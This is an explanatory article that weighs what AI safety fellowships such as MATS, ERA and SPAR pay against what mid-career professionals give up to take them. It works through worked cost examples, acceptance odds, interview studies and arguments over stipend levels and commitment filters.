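# AI safety fellowships on a stipend and what they cost mid-career professionals

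## What the fellowships pay and what an experienced professional gives up

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study how they work internally and build methods for keeping them under human control. Policy workers draft regulation and company safety rules, and devise ways to check that developers comply. Many newcomers enter the field through a fellowship, a programme usually lasting 8 to 16 weeks in which participants do research or policy work under a mentor. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide from May 2026, lists three uses for a fellowship: learning the skills, building a record (above all a paper) that selectors will recognise in later applications, and getting to know people in the field.

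Most full-time fellowships pay a stipend, which is a fixed sum towards living costs rather than a salary and usually comes without employment benefits. None guarantees a job afterwards. Students and recent graduates can accept these terms fairly easily, but people disagree about whether mid-career professionals can or should. "Mid-career" here means roughly ten or more years of work in another field, often with a family to support. Much of the disagreement is about the financial cost, which can be calculated.

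### The terms of three programmes

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) places fellows with research mentors in Berkeley and London. The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (ERA) takes about 30 to 35 people a round in Cambridge, England. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) runs online and is mostly part-time. The latest terms come from MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* and SPAR's website.

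| | MATS, Winter 2027 | ERA, Winter 2027 | SPAR, Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Berkeley or London; remote case by case | Cambridge; remote in some cases | Remote |
| Length | 12 weeks | 10 weeks | 3 months |
| Hours | 40 a week; 20 case by case | Full-time | 5 to 40 a week |
| Stipend | $1,600 a week, $19,200 in all | £10,000 | None |
| Housing | Provided | Not provided | Not applicable |
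| Other support in kind | Travel, weekday lunch and dinner | Travel, visa, meals in working hours | None |

ERA's Winter 2027 terms explicitly require fellows to find their own housing and pay for it from their stipend, which ERA set with housing costs in mind. Before applications opened for this round, ERA's home page listed lodging among the costs ERA covers.

SPAR did not pay its mentees in 2025, and *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* still classed it as unpaid in May 2026. The only money mentioned on SPAR's 2026 website is prize money for the best posters and talks at its closing conference, $7,000 in total the year before. A mentee can keep a salary but gives up free time. SPAR puts the usual load at 5 to 20 hours a week, or roughly 65 to 260 hours of evenings and weekends over three months. Parents of small children may have less time to spare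 than money.

MATS lets fellows work part-time, at 20 hours a week, only if they are "exceptionally strong candidates" with other serious responsibilities, and it reduces their stipend in proportion, to $9,600 over the 12 weeks. Fellows who need a J-1 visa cannot take the part-time option in the United States.

### Adding up the cost

What a professional gives up by taking a fellowship is its opportunity cost. As a sum:

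*cost = pay forgone − stipend + new household costs + pay lost in the job search afterwards + any lasting cut in pay*

The first two terms are simple arithmetic. The three salaries below are assumptions, picked to show the range, and every figure is before tax.

| | US software engineer at MATS | US graduate at MATS | UK policy adviser at ERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed salary | $180,000 | $45,000 | £60,000 |
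| Pay forgone | $41,500 | $10,400 | £11,500 |
| Stipend | $19,200 | $19,200 | £10,000 |
| Result | $22,300 short | $8,800 better off | £1,500 short |

The same MATS stipend is a pay rise for one person and a cut of more than half for another. The policy adviser, who may well have 15 years of experience, barely notices the difference. People who complain that fellowships are unaffordable for "experienced people" tend not to distinguish between these cases. On the stipend alone, the gap is a problem for software engineers, lawyers in private practice and others with high market salaries, but much less so for civil servants, academics and charity staff. Tax narrows the gap somewhat, because the lost pay would have been taxed at the person's highest rate, though MATS warns that fellows may owe tax on the stipend as well.

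The household term includes any bill that the fellowship creates, such as health insurance that an American employer used to pay for, extra childcare while one parent is away for three months, or a second rent. It excludes the mortgage, because the lost salary already includes the money that paid it, and adding it again would count that money twice.

The mortgage matters because the family cannot cut it. Suppose the engineer's household pays $3,500 a month for the mortgage, $2,000 for childcare and $2,000 to keep its health insurance. These bills total $7,500 a month before food, while MATS gives its stipend as $6,400 a month. Without a partner's income or savings, the household would run out of money, even if the fellowship proved worthwhile over a whole career.

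This is also why the free housing in the MATS package is worth so little to some fellows. Its cash value is the rent that the fellow stops paying elsewhere. A graduate who gives up a $300-a-week room for 12 weeks saves $3,600, and comes out about $12,400 ahead instead of $8,800. An engineer whose partner and children stay in the family home still has to pay for that home, so the free room spares the engineer a second rent but does not reduce the $22,300 gap. The free lunches and dinners also cover only the engineer, not the family.

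ERA fellows who keep a home elsewhere pay their own rent in Cambridge as well. If the policy adviser keeps a home in Leeds and rents a room in Cambridge at an assumed £250 a week, the shortfall grows from £1,500 to about £4,000. An adviser who can commute to Cambridge avoids the extra rent.

### What happens after the last week

For anyone who has to resign, the largest cost may be the fourth, income lost during a job search. For the engineer, who earns $15,000 a month, a four-month search costs $60,000 and brings the total to about $82,300. Nearly three-quarters of that total doesn't depend on the size of the stipend. The lost income exceeds the stipend gap after six and a half weeks of searching for the engineer, and in the second week for the policy adviser, whose gap is small.

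A four-month job search is only a possibility, so the total should include its cost weighted by its probability. Someone who puts the chance at one in three would add a third of the cost, or $20,000. The odds are hard to know. MATS counts 75% of its pre-2026 alumni as working in AI safety or security, but that figure doesn't show how long a new fellow will wait for a job. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that the whole move into the field takes a median of a year or more, usually including several programmes and some independent study.

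Extensions fill part of the income gap. MATS offers some fellows another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and about four in five of those who apply get one. ERA's *About the Fellowship* advertises funded positions of six months or more for its top fellows. For the engineer, six months on the MATS extension means giving up about another $44,000. That is less than the engineer would lose in four months with no income, and the engineer is doing research in the meantime, but it still adds to the first loss.

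An employer who will hold the job open removes most of this risk. ERA tells employed applicants that they will need to take leave, and offers to write letters of support to their employers. For the UK policy adviser, a ten-week unpaid sabbatical costs £1,500 plus rent. Resigning costs the same, plus £5,000 for each month without work afterwards. Getting leave therefore matters far more to the adviser than a few thousand pounds more in stipend would.

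The last term, a lasting cut in pay, depends on where the fellow ends up working. The best public figures on nonprofit salaries are getting old. For a review of salaries at MATS, which he helps run, Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, collected the pay that American AI safety and effective altruism organisations declared on their tax returns for 2019 to 2023. The most common level in 2023 was around $178,000. The returns cover officers, directors, key employees and the highest-paid staff earning over $100,000, which leaves out many people who earn less. Judging by the shape of the distribution, Kidd thinks the omission hardly changes the medians. Even so, these are mostly senior people's salaries, and a career-changer should not expect to start at that level.

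An engineer hired at $178,000 after the fellowship would lose almost nothing. One hired at an assumed $140,000 would lose $40,000 a year, which would exceed the whole stipend gap in under seven months. For a policy adviser or an academic, the change in salary could easily be a gain.

### Low-paid compared with what?

Neither MATS nor ERA pays badly by the standard of ordinary wages. Full-time American employees earned a median of $1,232 a week in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). The MATS stipend is 30% higher, equivalent to $83,200 a year, and comes with a free room.

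ERA's £1,000 a week would come to £52,000 over a full year. The British full-time median was £766.60 a week in April 2025, according to official figures reported by Employee Benefits, a trade magazine. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, estimates that median monthly pay grew by 4.6% in the year to October 2026, which would put the weekly median a little over £800 now. ERA would still pay roughly a fifth more than that, but its fellows have to pay Cambridge rents.

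Annualised figures make a stipend look more generous than it is, because nobody draws it for a year and it usually comes without a pension contribution or sick pay. But they show that the stipends are low only relative to what some applicants could earn elsewhere. A few programmes pay more. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists Astra, a five-month fellowship in Berkeley, at $8,400 a month.

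### The odds of getting in

All of this assumes an offer, and most applicants never get one. Figures in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* show 2,203 people applying for Summer 2026 and 126 receiving offers, or 5.7%. The odds varied by subject. Of those who chose the empirical track, where fellows run experiments on models, 6.4% got an offer. For policy and strategy it was 3.8%. (People could pick several tracks, so the groups overlap.)

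Career-changers who applied to the MATS empirical track got less credit for long experience in another field. Research skill made up half of an applicant's composite score, and MATS multiplied that half by 1.0 if the applicant's experience bore directly on the work, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant. If an applicant from machine learning and one from a distant field had equal raw marks in everything, the second would end up with a total one-fifth lower. The adjustment is reasonable, since a mentor has only 12 weeks and wants somebody who can start at once.

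Strong candidates also cannot be confident of admission. MATS (2026) compared applications from earlier cohorts with the ratings that mentors later gave the same fellows. The applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort, and MATS describes selection from applications as "fundamentally noisy".

SPAR is easier to get into. According to its *Advice for applying*, in autumn 2025 it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. ERA interviews roughly the top 20% of its applicants and does not give a final acceptance rate on its website.

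Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours applying to MATS, including a coding test and a work test, without getting an offer. The same applicant spent 9 hours on SPAR and 3.5 on ERA and got offers from both. At the engineer's rate of pay, 22 hours are worth about $1,900. Most rejected applicants are turned down at an earlier stage and spend less time.

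Pivotal, another research fellowship, puts its own acceptance rate at about 3.5% and has published a calculator to help people decide whether to bother. It comes down to this:

*expected value = chance of admission × (stipend + intangible value − income forgone) + £10 − cost of applying*

The £10 stands for what an applicant learns from the process. Intangible value covers everything else the fellowship brings: contacts, career prospects, and the good that the applicant expects to do. In Pivotal's first example, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of acceptance, would otherwise earn £3,000, puts the intangible value at £8,000 and spends £80 worth of time applying. With a £7,500 stipend, applying is worth about £180. In the second example, an early-career professional has a 10% chance, would otherwise earn £16,000, puts the intangible value at £10,000 and spends three hours applying, valued at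 £60 an hour. Applying is then worth minus £20, or plus £40 if it takes only two hours.

For a mid-career professional, the decision to apply depends almost entirely on the net value of a place, which is the stipend minus income forgone, plus any intangible benefits. For the engineer, the stipend minus income forgone is about −$22,300. Unless the engineer values the intangibles at more than that, applying is a mistake whatever the odds of admission, and better odds only increase the expected loss. Pivotal suggests that someone who believes AI safety is the most pressing problem in the world might reasonably value the chance to contribute at tens of thousands of pounds. Many applicants do believe this, and for them the net value can be positive. But they still need cash for expenses such as a mortgage, and the intangible benefits come as impact or career prospects.

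Pivotal concedes that its calculator counts every pound the same, whether losing it means saving slightly less this year or failing to pay the rent. The formula also counts nothing after the last day of the fellowship. With the four-month search included, the intangibles must be worth more than $82,300 to the engineer for applying to make sense. Some past fellows quit their jobs to take part, and Pivotal says the results were often good, but it admits that it is unclear how they would have entered that in the calculator.

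## The case that the fellowships shut experienced people out

Critics of the fellowships say that these costs keep out the very people the field most needs. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI safety organisations are short of experienced people.
2. The main way in is a fellowship, which asks a person to leave a job for about three months with no promise of another.
3. People with savings, a working partner or no dependents can accept those terms. Others who are just as able cannot.
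4. The fellowships therefore select for means as well as ability.

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a post on the effective altruism movement's online forum, calls it unreasonable to ask established people to quit their jobs and "join a weird three-month thing with no guarantee of a stable job". One reader replied that the inconvenience is a useful test of commitment, but conceded that family obligations would stop even some committed people.

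MATS could fill its places many times over and still miss some of the best people, so full programmes don't refute the argument. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. In those programmes, when an able person stays away, a place may go unfilled.

### What employers mean by experienced

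There is good evidence that the field is short of experienced people, but the kind of experience needed varies by job. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise others, so they hired only people who needed little supervision themselves. AI tools were increasing the demand for experience, because experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed and junior ones often accept it. But a senior researcher here means someone who can set a research agenda in AI safety, which a bank's head of engineering could not do on arrival. AI companies do want senior software engineers to build safety measures into their products, but they mostly fill these roles with people they already employ.

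Experienced people fit employers' needs more closely in policy work. Employers told MATS that the main gap was direct experience of government, much of which people can't learn from reading and which a civil servant with 15 years' experience already has. Yet one public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in American government, reports hearing from several people in AI safety that former government staff are too rigid and rule-bound for the work.

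BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten hiring managers and found that they wanted a strong record and a serious interest in AI risk, but not years in the field. BlueDot has an interest in this finding because it offers a course to supply the missing background. For senior operations jobs, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a choice between committed juniors and experienced people with little attachment to the mission. Similarly, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that it is hard to get hired as a grantmaker without both professional experience and knowledge of the field.

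The shortage is mostly of people who have both professional experience and knowledge of AI safety, so it matters how long an experienced outsider needs to learn the field. Uladzislau Linnik and Enisa Ismaili run GenerAISts, a project on the shortage of "generalists", the field's word for people who run organisations and programmes rather than do research. Their first article draws on seven interviews and one written reply from a handful of organisations. Several participants thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgment takes years to develop. One organisation had hired somebody with no AI safety background to deal with outside institutions, and reported that the new hire picked up the context in weeks and was very effective.

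Others disagree. A reader who used to run an AI safety group for Australia and New Zealand doubted that anyone could do it in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring. Linnik and Ismaili's participants disagreed with each other about research managers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that people who build the field, by running fellowships or advising donors, need knowledge that no other profession provides, and its author needed a six-month fellowship to gain that knowledge.

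If weeks are enough to learn the material, a head of operations who takes three months off to study full-time gives up far more than the learning requires. But fellows also leave with a reference. The employers MATS interviewed put most weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted. Someone who can't take three months off misses the recommendation as well as the teaching.

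The argument is weaker for generalists, for whom the size of the MATS stipend hardly matters because research fellowships were never really open to them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, and says that applicants without research skills are unlikely to get in. When Linnik, who has more than ten years' experience building up small businesses, looked for programmes aimed at generalists, he found about six. He applied to four and got into one.

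Generalists usually get into AI safety through personal contacts, but a few come straight from other industries. Joping Chai joined the research organisation Apollo Research from outside the AI safety community after jobs in consulting, online retail and Singapore's public service, according to *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the announcement of a panel discussion.

### What 25 interviews found

A second study by Linnik and Ismaili, in 2026, gives the fullest account of what experienced people go through. They interviewed 18 professionals who were seriously trying to enter AI safety, and 7 people who led organisations or specialised in recruitment and training. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience, and some had more than 30. They came from fields including technology, law, government, healthcare and education. Thirteen people called the move into AI safety the most complicated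 career change they had ever made.

At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Others kept their jobs and put in hundreds of hours on the side. Three said they could afford the move themselves but knew people who couldn't. Three had won either a place on a paid fellowship or a transition grant, which pays a person's living costs while they change careers. Seven eventually felt that continuing was unsustainable. After long efforts to get in by the usual routes, five started building something of their own and three more were considering it.

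Money was only part of what wore people down. Organisations gave little or no feedback, so many people could not tell whether they had any chance. Leaders of training programmes told some of them that they should consider another direction.

Hiring was slow as well. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. It was more than this person would have expected for a higher-level job in another industry. For the software engineer in the earlier example, eight months without pay would cost $120,000.

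Employers disagreed about the quality of applicants. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people a round who looked ready to go forward, but another organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* takes the more pessimistic view that hundreds apply for many generalist jobs and almost none meet the employer's expectations. This matters for the critics' case because training applicants is worth paying for if most of them fall short. If good applicants are already waiting for jobs, the fault lies with hiring, and cheaper access to fellowships would mostly add to the number waiting.

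Five people involved in hiring described screening questions that tested candidates' familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events they had attended, which programmes they had completed and whether they used the right vocabulary. Candidates gain this familiarity by spending time in the community, often unpaid. Their finances can therefore affect selection again at the hiring stage, even if they never applied for a fellowship.

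The study can't be used to estimate how common these experiences are. The sample is small, and most of the professionals came forward through Linnik and Ismaili's first article, which was about how hard it is to get in, so people with a grievance had more reason to respond. Linnik and Ismaili were themselves changing careers at their own expense, and they acknowledged in that article that this inclined them to see a problem. They also did not separate interviewees who had found work from those still looking. Because the interviews cover the whole move into the field, they cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from fellowships.

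### People who have described it in public

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) gives one of the more detailed public accounts. Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months treating paid work "like a side project" while volunteering to redesign websites for two AI safety organisations. Marais also took courses, attended conferences and sought careers advice. By June 2026, Marais had promising leads but no confirmed contract. When told about a new residency for generalists, Marais hoped for opportunities that did not require moving away for months.

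Karen Maria Alston, replying to Marais, described a similar path and asked whether the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of Alston's career mentors was leaving AI safety because they had family obligations and needed an income. Elsewhere on the forum, Davidson wrote that moving into the field takes months of work, which people typically fund themselves, and that those in mid-career or later have less flexibility.

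These accounts make it believable that family and money drive capable people away. But Marais, Alston and Davidson describe the career move as a whole, and none of them reports turning down a fellowship place because of children or a mortgage. Marais mainly complains about unpaid work, which a fellowship with a stipend would have reduced.

### Barriers that interlock

People from outside the English-speaking world have more to overcome than lost pay. An editor who spent 15 years in Russian-language media before moving to the United States and into AI safety has argued that the barriers of money, contacts, credentials and language reinforce one another.

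Employers may discount a foreign degree or fail to recognise the seniority of a job held abroad. An applicant can partly make up for this with visible work, such as a test of an AI model's behaviour, so the editor considers credentials one of the easier barriers. But such work takes a long time alongside a full-time job, and a person with a family has few free evenings.

Contacts are harder to make for people who live outside the United States and Britain, where many of the main conferences take place. People who watch online can see the talks but miss the conversations in the corridor, where attendees hear about projects and get introductions. Those who go in person have to pay for travel and perhaps a visa, and miss time at work, often on a salary worth much less in dollars.

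Writing conventions matter as well as grammar. AI safety circles expect writers to state how confident they are and lay out their assumptions. Someone from a tradition where authoritative writers synthesise without visibly hedging may come across as a weaker thinker.

Each of these problems makes another harder to solve. Applicants need money to meet people, and they need people to explain which work would impress an employer and how to write about it. The editor's typical applicant would therefore need both introductions and a grant that covers rent.

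The editor bases this diagnosis on personal experience rather than a survey, and it fits some people much better than others. Money is the only problem for a Canadian engineer with a large mortgage and friends at AI companies, and more of it would solve that problem. A policy specialist in Kazakhstan might need a higher stipend and still find that it isn't enough.

### Who applies, and who never does

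Statistics on fellows could test part of this. MATS (2026) puts the share of international fellows at roughly 50%, so foreign nationality alone does not bar people from its programme. But "international" covers a Canadian with an Oxford doctorate as well as a mid-career editor from Moscow. The figure also does not show how many fellows had long careers behind them, or anything about their gender or race.

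An older MATS survey suggests that money may be a barrier. Over the Winter 2023–24 programme, fellows came to see fewer obstacles to a career in AI safety overall, but they came to see funding as more of an obstacle. The survey covered only people who had been accepted and had taken up their places.

Programmes can use their own records to compare applicants with the people they admit, by age, gender, race, country and years of work. This would show whether selectors favour younger applicants. But the critics worry mainly about people who look at the terms and never apply, and applicant data doesn't include them.

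The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, avoided this problem when it studied its own early-career fellowships. It compared people who applied between 2018 and 2020 with all the eligible researchers in Britain (Royal Society, 2025). The applicants were less diverse in gender and ethnicity than the eligible group, a difference that comparing applicants with winners would not have shown.

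AI safety programmes would find this harder to copy. The Royal Society can define its eligible group as postdoctoral researchers in one country, whereas MATS accepts applications from adults of any nationality and background. It is safe to infer that the cost deters some experienced professionals who would make good fellows, since people whose households would run out of money by the second month cannot take up a place. Nobody can say whether there are dozens or thousands of them, or how many would have been chosen over the people who now get in.

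### The programmes' reply

MATS says it wants experienced people. On its *Summer 2025* page, it welcomed all levels of experience, required no background in AI safety, and offered to let fellows with "urgent prior commitments" arrive late or leave early. In its call for the Autumn 2026 round, MATS (2026) again said that people from a wide range of career stages could contribute.

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the programmes turn older applicants away on principle, but it does little about cost. Although a later start helps someone working out a notice period, it doesn't pay for childcare in the remaining weeks. The half-time option at MATS would help a parent more, but few applicants qualify for it. Still, "shut out" is too strong for anyone who can find five or ten hours a week for a SPAR project and can do without the full-time programmes' funding.

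MATS's *Autumn 2026* round was also the first with a track for people who want to found organisations or build up the field, which gives some generalists a way in. The main programme is still full-time, so a head of operations with two children now faces the same choice as the engineer.

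## The case for modest stipends and full-time commitment

Defenders of the present terms can accept that a MATS place costs the engineer $22,300 and still think there are better uses for the money. They can argue that fellows are students, that higher pay would mean fewer places, that low pay keeps out people who don't care about the work, and that jobs are scarcer than fellowships.

### Training rather than employment

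MATS calls itself an educational research nonprofit, and students normally pay for their education. If the engineer retrained through a one-year master's degree instead, with nine months out of work, they would lose $135,000 in pay and spend an assumed $40,000 on tuition, for a total cost of $175,000. Compared with that, the MATS stipend looks like a generous scholarship.

Fellows seem to come for the teaching and for each other's company. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people replied. Of those, 72% said mentorship was a significant part of the value, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. The stipend had reached $4,800 a month by the last of those programmes, yet 30% said they would have taken part without one.

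A fellowship is also a fairly cheap way to find out who is good at research, which is hard to tell from applications. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found no feature that strongly predicted mentors' ratings in all three cohorts it covered, and calls fine ranking among the best applicants "largely guesswork". If nobody can pick the best researchers from their applications, it makes sense to try out many people briefly before anyone commits to paying them a salary.

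The comparison with a degree works for people who would otherwise take one. Most professionals with 15 years' experience already have a degree, and their alternative is to stay in their job. Those who want another degree can often study part-time and keep their salary. The trial is also not cheap for someone who has to resign, since a four-month job search would raise the engineer's cost to $82,300.

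Fellows also produce research that other people use. In the same survey, 68% had published work on AI alignment during or since the programme. That makes them partly junior researchers, who usually get a salary. MATS asked only people who had taken up a place whether they would have come unpaid, so the 30% figure excludes anyone who stayed away because they couldn't live on the stipend.

### What a fixed budget buys

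While raising money for 2026, Kidd estimated that each additional MATS fellow would cost $40,800. For Summer 2026, MATS offered fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing power to run experiments. If Kidd's estimate includes those amounts, the remaining $13,800 covers housing, meals, travel and extra staff time. The estimate probably excludes costs that don't depend on the number of fellows.

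The Winter 2027 terms are more generous. On top of the $19,200 stipend, MATS offers monthly compute allowances of up to $16,000 for technical projects and $8,000 for others. If the remaining costs haven't changed, a technical fellow who uses the whole allowance costs $81,000 and a non-technical fellow who does so costs $57,000.

Now take a budget that pays for exactly 100 fellows and raise everybody's stipend. This is how many places remain:

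| Rise in each stipend | Summer 2026, $40,800 a fellow | Winter 2027 non-technical, $57,000 | Winter 2027 technical, $81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 89 | 92 | 94 |
| $10,000 | 80 | 85 | 89 |
| $22,300 | 65 | 72 | 78 |

The last row shows the stipend rise that would close the engineer's gap on the Winter 2027 terms. Funding it would mean cutting 22 to 28 of every 100 places, and much of the money would go to people like the graduate, who already comes out ahead. MATS turns away more than nine in ten applicants, so it doesn't need to pay more to fill its places. Because it can't rank its best applicants reliably, the fellows it turned away to fund the rise would probably be about as good as the ones it kept.

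This is a strong argument against raising every stipend, but a much weaker one against paying some fellows more. If 10 fellows in 100 received the extra $22,300, a technical round would lose about three places and a non-technical one about four. Pivotal Research already pays by seniority, with fellows receiving £6,000 over nine weeks and senior fellows £8,000. The extra £2,000 would cover little of a mortgage and childcare, though.

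The budget is also less fixed than the calculation assumes. Between Summer 2026 and Winter 2027, MATS raised the stipend by $4,200 and the compute spending limit for each technical fellow by $36,000. The extra compute may well be worth it, since some experiments are impossible without it, but MATS evidently found room for a large new cost. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. MATS is moving to three rounds a year. If each round took 120 people, paying each fellow another $22,300 would cost $8 million a year, about 5% of the team's 2025 grants. The money would still have to come out of other grants, so the funder would need to believe that experienced fellows were worth more than the grants it cut.

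### Low pay as a test of commitment

A modest stipend might screen out applicants who care less about the mission, because giving up income is harder to fake than writing in an application that they worry about AI. Programmes have reason to want this screening, since a fellow can take the training and then build more powerful AI. One researcher reviewed the profiles of more than 600 fellows and alumni and estimated that about 4.5% were working at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

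A reader who replied to the proposal for recruiting experienced people called such filters "underrated". They also doubted that organisers could tell who was committed before a workshop began, and cited Chesterton's fence, the principle that you shouldn't remove a barrier until you know why somebody put it there.

The same reader's concession about family obligations is more damaging than it looks. People will take a place if they value the work at least as much as the money they lose by coming, which for the engineer is $22,300. The graduate gains $8,800 and so has a financial reason to accept even with no interest in AI safety. The stipend is therefore a demanding test of commitment for the engineer and no test for the graduate. Among engineers who care equally about the work, it favours those with savings or a working partner.

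Experimental evidence indicates that a shortage of cash stops willing people from taking a job. Teach For America places graduates as teachers in poor American communities, and offers grants and loans to help them through the summer before their first pay. In *Liquidity Affects Job Choice*, Coffman, Conlon and colleagues (2019) randomly increased these packages for some of the nearly 7,300 prospective teachers who had asked for help. Among the neediest tenth, 61% joined without the increase. An extra $600 loan raised that share by 12.2 percentage points, and an extra $600 grant raised it by 11.4 points.

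The loan had as much effect as the grant, even though the teachers had to pay it back. It didn't raise teachers' pay, so those who responded must already have wanted the job and been short of cash. The other nine-tenths didn't respond, even to an extra $1,800. Most of the money spent on raising every stipend a little might therefore change nobody's decision. The amounts were also tiny compared with the engineer's gap, and the job came with a salary for two years.

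### Does better pay attract the wrong people?

Three field experiments bear on the filter more directly. All of them involved recruitment for public service in poorer countries, and they don't agree.

In 2011 the Mexican government wanted to hire 350 development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) studied a recruitment drive that advertised 5,000 pesos a month at some randomly chosen sites and 3,750 at the rest. The 2,254 applicants sat a three-hour exam that measured their IQ, personality and attitude to public service.

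J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* reports that the higher wage attracted more able people. They scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test, roughly three points on a conventional scale, and had earned 22% more in their last job. They also scored slightly higher on motivation for public service, though they would be expected to score lower if low pay selected for commitment. About 58% accepted an offer, compared with 43% at the lower wage. At the lower wage, people were less likely to accept a job the further it was from home, but at the higher wage distance made almost no difference. Dal Bó and colleagues did not test whether the better-paid recruits did better work.

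A trial in Uganda found nearly the opposite. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting village women as part-time health promoters, who visit households and also sell them medicines and groceries. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied what the recruitment leaflets said about earnings. Some leaflets gave the most that promoters earned in a month (200,000 shillings), some the average (30,000) and some the least (7,000) (Deserranno 2016, the trial's public registration). Actual pay was the same everywhere.

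J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that advertising the highest earnings figure attracted three applicants per vacancy instead of two, but discouraged women who had volunteered in health care before. It also made people more likely to see the job as mainly about making money. Women recruited with the lowest figure carried out more checks on pregnant women and new mothers. Those recruited with the highest were 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years.

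*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia that varied advertised career prospects instead of pay. The government was hiring health workers for remote villages. In half of the 48 districts, its posters promised a route to becoming a nurse or clinical officer, while in the other half they appealed to people who wanted to serve their community. Neither poster mentioned pay, and everyone hired had the same career prospects.

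The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. These applicants were on average slightly less attached to their communities, though that difference could be chance. The applicants with the best results showed no such difference, and the selection panels hired mostly from this group. The people hired through the career posters made 29% more household visits, and in the areas they served the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower.

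Ashraf and colleagues have an explanation that fits the engineer's case well. Able people have good alternatives, so they apply for a modestly paid public job only if they care about it. Better rewards attract more able people, but the most able still have to care a great deal to apply. If MATS raised its stipend by $10,000, the engineer would still lose $12,300 by coming.

The Ugandan result probably differs for several reasons. The job was new and half commercial, so applicants had to guess from the pay what sort of job it was. The highest pay figure shown to applicants was nearly 30 times the lowest, whereas the wages in Mexico differed by a third. Many women who read the highest figure went on to earn far less, and Ashraf and colleagues point out that disappointed recruits were more likely to leave. BRAC had only two or three applicants per vacancy, so it had little chance to screen out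 anyone who came for the money.

Fellowships look more like the Mexican and Zambian recruitment drives on most of these points. The latest rise in the MATS stipend, 28%, is close to the pay gap in the Mexican experiment. Applicants can read about the research before they apply, and MATS has far more applicants per place than either government had. But the Zambian result depended on panels picking the most able people, which MATS finds hard. The average applicant in Zambia was also about 26, and the Mexican drive recruited through community colleges, so the two experiments provide little evidence about parents with mortgages. A moderate rise probably wouldn't fill the fellowships with people who don't care about AI safety, but a very large one advertised as the main attraction might.

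### Jobs as the real bottleneck

The last argument for modest stipends is that they don't hold people back. A reader replying to a call for more fellowships argued that the field has too few paid positions. People who finish a programme and find no job will forget most of what they learned, or leave. Better stipends would attract more people but wouldn't create jobs for them.

This argument also concerns the interests of mid-career professionals themselves. Every month in the queue costs the engineer $15,000. A higher stipend could draw a parent out of a secure job and leave the family worse off than if the programme had never made the offer.

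There are some signs of a queue for fellowships. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 Summer 2026 applicants, about 26% of the total, who had applied to MATS before, though they were not necessarily waiting for a job. The review of alumni profiles covered 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal, and found that 21.5% had done more than one. After their main fellowship, 11.1% went on to another; the rate was 20.2% for ERA and 6.9% for MATS.

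Repeat fellowships could mean that people can't find work, or that some need six months of training instead of three. Extensions are also ambiguous, because they may lead to a job or just postpone the search for one. Pivotal Research's *AI Safety Research Fellow* reports that 70% of those who applied for an extension in one cohort got one, compared with four in five at MATS. Both rates cover only the people who applied.

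MATS counts 75% of its pre-2026 alumni as working in the field, which is better than a long queue for jobs would suggest, but that count can include people without salaried jobs. In the 2024 survey, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or the control of AI systems, and another 29% were doing independent research. One respondent had been applying for years for jobs compatible with their "constraints", and had found living on short-term grants too stressful. MATS treats the results of its larger 2025 survey, which had 123 respondents, as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to reply.

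None of these figures shows what MATS added, because none has a comparison group. MATS selects strong candidates, many of whom would have found work in the field anyway. If 60% of fellows would have, the programme made the difference for 15 in every 100 rather than 75. The 60% is hypothetical, but the published figures are consistent with it, and also with 20%.

They also don't show how older fellows fare, since none of them separates mid-career fellows from recent graduates. An overall rate of 75% could combine 80% for people in their twenties with 40% for people in their forties, or the reverse. The MATS analysis of mentors' ratings took account of education, test scores and the reviewers' marks, but not age or years of work.

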